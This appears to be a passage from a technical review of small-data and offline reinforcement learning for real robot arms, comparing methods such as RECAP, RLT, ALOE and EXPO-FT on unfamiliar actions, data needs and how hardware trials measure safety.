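Misses are unlikely to be independent on a real arm, because neighbouring states are similar and a blind spot in the filter covers many of them. If misses came in runs of ten steps at the same overall rate, the chance of a run occurring in one minute would be only about 6%. But each run would let through a second of dangerous actions, which leaves more time for an accident than a single bad command.

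False alarms add up as well. A filter that wrongly rejects 1% of familiar actions would interrupt the arm about six times a minute.

At ten steps per second, keeping the risk of a miss below 1% over one minute means the miss rate per step can be at most about 1 in 60,000. Over an eight-hour day of 288,000 steps, it can be at most about 1 in 29 million. Showing even the one-minute rate with 95% confidence would take about 180,000 independent steps without a miss, or five hours of operation. Steps a tenth of a second apart are far from independent, so the test would have to run for much longer.

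## What has been shown on real robots with little data?

A small dataset leaves more actions unfamiliar, so the critic has to extrapolate more often. It also gives the detector fewer examples of familiar actions. Dividing the speed range of each of an arm's seven joints into ten bins gives ten million combinations. A dataset of 100,000 steps, almost three hours of movement at ten steps a second, can include at most 1% of them, even without accounting for the arm's state at each step.

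For the detector, the number of separate reaches matters more than the number of rows. Suppose one reach in a hundred includes an ordinary but uncommon movement, such as a small backward correction. With fifty recorded reaches, there is a 61% chance that none includes it, and the detector will then probably flag the movement as OOD. With five hundred, the chance falls below 1%.

The engineer could make the detector more tolerant by smoothing its density estimate more, but it would then also accept more movements that nobody made. Under a common rule for choosing the amount of smoothing, an estimate in seven dimensions with a hundredth of the data is smoothed about 1.5 times as far in every direction. The region that counts as close to a recorded action then has about 19 times the volume.

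### Why the problem is less severe than the count suggests

An arm usually responds smoothly, so a recorded movement also helps predict what slightly faster and slower ones would do. Counting bins ignores this and treats every combination of speeds as something to learn separately. If each recording is informative about the neighbouring bin on either side for each of the seven joints, it covers 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations instead of one.

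The joints also move together. If all the reaches combine two basic patterns of joint movement, each divided into ten bins, there are only 100 combinations to cover. 100,000 steps would then give an average of 1,000 examples of each.

When a robot makes contact with an object, two nearly identical movements can end differently, so a recording of one is poor evidence about the other. In *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), a robot had to plug in an Ethernet cable, and small errors in angle typically made the connector catch on the housing.

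### Early comparisons on hardware

Two broad comparisons from 2022 and 2023 are now mainly of historical interest. *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) compared offline reinforcement learning methods with imitation learning on four tabletop tasks, using more than 6,500 trajectories collected over more than 800 robot hours. The data came from safe operation on related tasks, whereas simulated benchmarks often use data recorded while an agent learns. Offline reinforcement learning could outperform imitation by drawing on varied sources of data. But the two approaches worked best with different kinds of motor command, so a ranking from one kind may not hold for another.

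*Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (2023) provided recordings of a three-fingered robot pushing and lifting a cube, and let other researchers run their policies on the physical robot. The recordings came from capable agents trained in simulation, so they are a weak guide to learning from careful human operators, whose data vary less.

Neither comparison was small. Eight hundred hours is a hundred eight-hour days.

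### Learning only from recorded actions

Recent systems start from a vision-language-action (VLA) model, the kind of large pretrained policy that RankQ improved. A VLA model outputs a *chunk*, a sequence of future actions, instead of a single action. In the Ethernet task, the learner controls chunks of ten actions, and each action has 14 numbers. If each number is divided into ten bins, there are 10¹⁴⁰ possible chunks, so no dataset could cover them. The pretrained model makes learning feasible by generating a few plausible ones.

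Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi_{0.6}^*$*, improved such a model without ever asking a critic about a new action. Their method, RECAP, trains a value function V that depends only on what the robot observes and the instruction. Its targets are the recorded outcomes of whole episodes, so there is no bootstrapping. Each step before success costs 1, and a failure adds a large penalty. RECAP then judges a recorded action by its *advantage*, which compares the situation before it with the situation N steps later:

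$$A=\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r_{t+k}+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

If V predicts 20 more steps to success and five steps later predicts 12, the advantage is −5 − 12 + 20 = 3, because the robot has progressed three steps further than expected. RECAP uses N = 50 steps, or one second of movement, when it improves a policy on a particular task.

The policy trains on all the recordings, good and bad, with an extra text input that labels each action's advantage as positive or negative. When the robot works on its own, the label is always positive. Amin and colleagues set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from new attempts usually counts as positive. Weighted imitation, by contrast, gives poor actions so little weight that it loses most of the useful information in them.

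The policy can still produce an action at run time that is not in its training data. RECAP has an optional setting that exaggerates the label's effect on the policy's output. Amin and colleagues found that high values of this setting can push actions towards the edge of the learned distribution and make the robot's motions too aggressive. Critics trained offline also tend to favour extreme actions, but no critic scored the actions here.

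*Posterior-transition reweighting* (PTR) needs neither a critic nor rewards. In *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) train a scorer on a matching task. Given the robot's situation and a recorded action, the scorer must pick out what the cameras recorded afterwards from a pool that also contains observations from other moments. With 50 candidates, random guessing gives the correct one a probability of 2%. At a temperature setting of 1, the action counts three times as much in imitation if the scorer gives the correct observation 6%, and half as much if it gives 1%. The weights stay between 0.25 and 4, so the policy cannot drift far from the recorded mixture.

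Zhang and colleagues tested PTR on 12 physical tasks with three kinds of robot and report that it is generally effective. They argue that hesitant or clumsy demonstrations receive less weight because their consequences are less distinctive. That is plausible for hesitation, but accidents can have very distinctive consequences. A toppled cup is easy to recognise, so PTR could increase the weight of the movement that knocked it over, because the score does not measure whether an outcome was good.

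### Asking the critic about new actions

The method in *RL Token*, called RLT, does query the critic on actions that the data may not contain. It freezes the VLA and trains two small networks, a policy and a critic, while the robot practises. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(x,a)-\beta\,\|a-\tilde a\|^2\big]$$

where x is a compressed summary of the VLA's internal signals plus the robot's own position readings, a is the policy's chunk, and ã is the chunk that the VLA proposes. This is close to TD3+BC, but the penalty measures distance from a fresh proposal instead of a recorded action. The difference matters when there are two good solutions. In the earlier box example, the VLA proposes either the left detour or the right one, and RLT adjusts that proposal. It has no reason to average the two and drive into the box.

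Xu and colleagues removed parts of RLT one at a time on the Ethernet task. Performance dropped most when they set β to zero, which lets the policy choose any action the critic rates highly. This is direct evidence from a real robot, though on only one task, that a critic's values are unreliable far from known behaviour, even when the robot can test those values by acting on them.

HIL-SERL, an older online method that has no VLA to propose actions, failed on the same task. Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to a control rate of 50 steps per second instead of the original 10, and to the lack of a box limiting where the robot could explore. Such a box is a hand-made restriction on actions, and its role is easy to overlook when a method succeeds.

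RLT also learned a useful action that was not in the demonstrations. When an insertion failed at first, the robot kept pressing and wiggled the connector slightly until it slid in. In half of its attempts, it finished the insertion phase faster than in any human demonstration. The robot could discover that this unfamiliar action worked because it was allowed to try it.

*Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) describes Real-Time EXPO-FT, which is closer to BCQ. The VLA proposes several action chunks, a small network edits each by a bounded amount, and the critic picks the best original or edited chunk. The same procedure chooses the next action in the critic's targets. The critic therefore evaluates new actions, but only within a fixed distance of a chunk the VLA proposed.

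EXPO-FT also deals with a source of unfamiliar actions that offline benchmarks leave out. A large model takes time to compute an action, and the robot keeps moving meanwhile. Suppose one computation takes 0.25 seconds and the arm acts ten times a second. The new action then arrives three steps, or 0.3 seconds, late. A gripper moving toward a cup at 0.3 m/s travels 9 cm in that time, so an action chosen for 10 cm from the cup is carried out at 1 cm, where no operator would have used it. The editing network and the critic in EXPO-FT both use the latest observation, so they can correct an outdated proposal.

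*ALOE* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) queries the critic on new actions but never trains the policy to copy them. The critic's targets use action chunks sampled from the current policy, and the data may cover these chunks poorly. The policy learns by imitating recorded chunks, each weighted according to how far its value exceeds the average value of the policy's own chunks.

An overestimate does less damage in this arrangement. Suppose a recorded chunk is worth 0.8 and the policy's chunks are worth 0.7, but the critic estimates the policy's chunks at 1.0. With ALOE's temperature of 0.5, the recorded chunk's weight falls from 1.22 to 0.67. The robot learns less from a good example, but it isn't trained to imitate the overrated action. Inflated targets can still raise the estimates for recorded chunks, so ALOE computes the weights from the lowest estimate in an ensemble of critics.

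Yang and colleagues tested this on a sorting task with objects that the robot had not seen in training. The success rate was 60% with a single critic, 45% with the mean of two, 70% with the lower of two and 75% with the lowest of four. Oddly, one critic beat the average of two, but each figure has a standard error of about 6 points, so part of the pattern may be chance. The new objects also make the state unfamiliar whatever the robot does, so the test does not isolate the effect of unfamiliar actions.

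In a simpler check on unfamiliar actions, they made the robot shake at random and found that the critic scored this lower than a precise insertion. However, random shaking is easier to recognize as unfamiliar than a movement that is slightly too fast.

### Do the rankings hold on hardware?

Yang and colleagues compared ALOE with DAgger, which imitates successful recordings and human corrections, and with AWR, which uses weighted imitation and a critic that estimates the value of states only. They also ran their own version of RECAP on one task. The table gives success rates over 60 trials of each final policy.

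| Task | DAgger | AWR | RECAP | ALOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a phone | 43% | 65% | – | 80% |
| Folding laundry | 43% | 52% | – | 59% |
| Sorting products | 82% | 80% | – | 87% |
| Assembling a phone kit | 55% | 80% | 70% | 95% |

ALOE came first on every task, but it led the next method by only three trials in sorting and about four in laundry, and chance could easily produce gaps that small. Its nine-trial lead over AWR in kit assembly is much more convincing. The same gap in packing is borderline, because success rates near the middle of the range vary more by chance.

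AWR beat RECAP in this comparison. In the laundry tests by Amin and colleagues, however, RECAP had far higher *throughput* (successful completions per hour) than AWR. Both results can be true, because AWR reached a reasonable success rate in the laundry tests but worked slowly, while Yang and colleagues used a different base model and measured only success in assembly. Still, the ranking changed with the laboratory, the task and the measure, so it is a weak basis for choosing a method for another robot.

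### How much data is "little"?

| Method and task | New robot experience | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| RECAP, making espresso | 414 autonomous episodes, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled |
| RECAP, T-shirts and shorts | 600 autonomous episodes | Throughput up by half |
| RLT, four precision tasks | 15 minutes to 5 hours each | Hardest phase up to 3 times as fast |
| ALOE, packing a phone | 250 successful trajectories, plus failures | Success from 5% to 80% |
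| ALOE, assembling a phone kit | About 300 successful trajectories, plus failures | Success from 10% to 95% |
| Real-Time EXPO-FT, four fast-moving tasks | At most 10 minutes | Average success from 42% to 97% |

These amounts are small only because the robots had already been trained on a lot of other data. RECAP's pretraining used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. RLT needed another 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations for each task before practice began, and ALOE needed 50 to 150 demonstrations. The results therefore don't show what an engineer could achieve with ten minutes of recordings and no pretrained model.

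Collecting robot data also takes longer than the data itself lasts. In the Ethernet task, RLT overtook the alternatives after about five minutes of data from the critical phase, but the experiment had been running for about 40 minutes by then. RECAP's 843 espresso episodes would total about 47 hours if each took the full 200 seconds allowed in the evaluation, not counting cleanup.

All of this data also came from new trials, which, unlike a fixed dataset, can correct a critic's overestimates. Each round of RECAP's training is called offline, but the method collects new episodes between rounds. The success of these systems therefore supports small amounts of targeted practice more than purely offline learning.

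More data did not always help, and early gains could be small even when later ones were large. ALOE's success rate in packing a phone was 5% before practice, and then 10%, 15%, 45%, 65% and 80% after successive rounds that each added 50 successful trajectories. On the same task, DAgger's success rate rose to 55% and then fell to 43% in the last round. RECAP's throughput in assembling cardboard boxes dropped after the first round but doubled overall.

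These curves mix the effect of a larger dataset with the effect of a better policy collecting the new data, since both change each round. Separating the two effects would require training the same method on random subsets of one fixed dataset.

### Checking for unfamiliar conditions before deployment

The five VLA methods limit unfamiliar actions through imitation, distance penalties or a choice among proposed actions. None of them uses an explicit detector to decide whether the robot is ready to work in a new setting.

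*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) presents Uncertainty-Aware RL (UARL) as a way to prepare a policy without risky trials in the place where it will be used. UARL trains an ensemble of critics in simulation and treats their disagreement as a sign of unfamiliar conditions. It then gradually widens the range of the simulator's properties and trains further where disagreement is high. For the cup task, the wider range could include heavier cups or a more slippery table.

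The method reduces the need for dangerous practice, and its tests included both simulated robots and a real four-legged one. However, it detects unfamiliar conditions rather than individual unfamiliar actions. Like other ensemble detectors, it can also miss an error that all its critics share.

### Success is not a safety measurement

Most of these trials measured whether the robot finished the task. Safety affects the results only through what counts as a failure. In RECAP's espresso task, a trial fails if the robot drops the filter holder or spills the coffee. In ALOE's tasks, a trial fails if the robot collides with the table while folding laundry, squeezes other objects while sorting, or drops the phone while packing.

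A single success rate combines accidents with harmless failures. ALOE failed to pack the phone in 12 of 60 trials, and its success rate would be 80% whether it ran out of time or dropped the phone in all 12. Amin and colleagues report that most of RECAP's failures in box assembly were time-outs. For the other tasks, neither group gives separate counts of collisions or drops.

Xu and colleagues also do not report contact forces, only success and speed. RLT became faster by pressing and wiggling the connector. This new technique may have been gentle, but the results do not show whether it puts more strain on the port than a human operator would.

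Human interventions come closest to a safety measure. In phone assembly, Yang and colleagues found that the share of recorded frames in which a person was steering fell from 81.2% to 6.0% over the rounds of training. However, operators stepped in after ordinary mistakes as well as to prevent damage, and long interventions add more frames than short ones, so the share could fall even if the number of near-accidents stayed the same.

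If a supervisor catches the arm just before it drops the phone, the number of accidents during practice also underestimates how many the policy would have caused alone. ALOE ends such an attempt and labels it a failure, so its critic can learn about danger without an actual accident. This partly solves the earlier problem that careful operators leave no recordings of violations.

Amin and colleagues report that RECAP learned without any intervention data to fold a shirt with its collar facing up, and succeeded 97% of the time. But their appendix lists 658 correction episodes for what appears to be the same experiment. The policy may well have improved as much as they report, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the robot's own practice.

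Dong and colleagues averaged 29 successes in 30 trials with no human intervention during training. They chose tasks such as balancing a ball and kicking in table soccer, where a mistake usually does little harm. Recovery RL is unusual among the hardware trials described here because it measured constraint violations directly.

None of these hardware studies varied the size of the dataset while counting safety violations. The closest evidence is from simulation, where MoViL's safety classifiers did about as well with a quarter of their data. It is therefore unknown how quickly a physical robot becomes more dangerous as its dataset shrinks, or whether a detector fails before the policy does.

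Part of the reason is that experiments can require many hours of robot time and many accidents. Suppose a policy trained on a small dataset causes an accident in 5% of trials, and a larger dataset halves that rate. An experiment would need about 900 trials with each dataset to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 200 seconds a trial, the robot would run for 50 hours with each dataset and have about 45 accidents with the smaller one and 22 with the larger.
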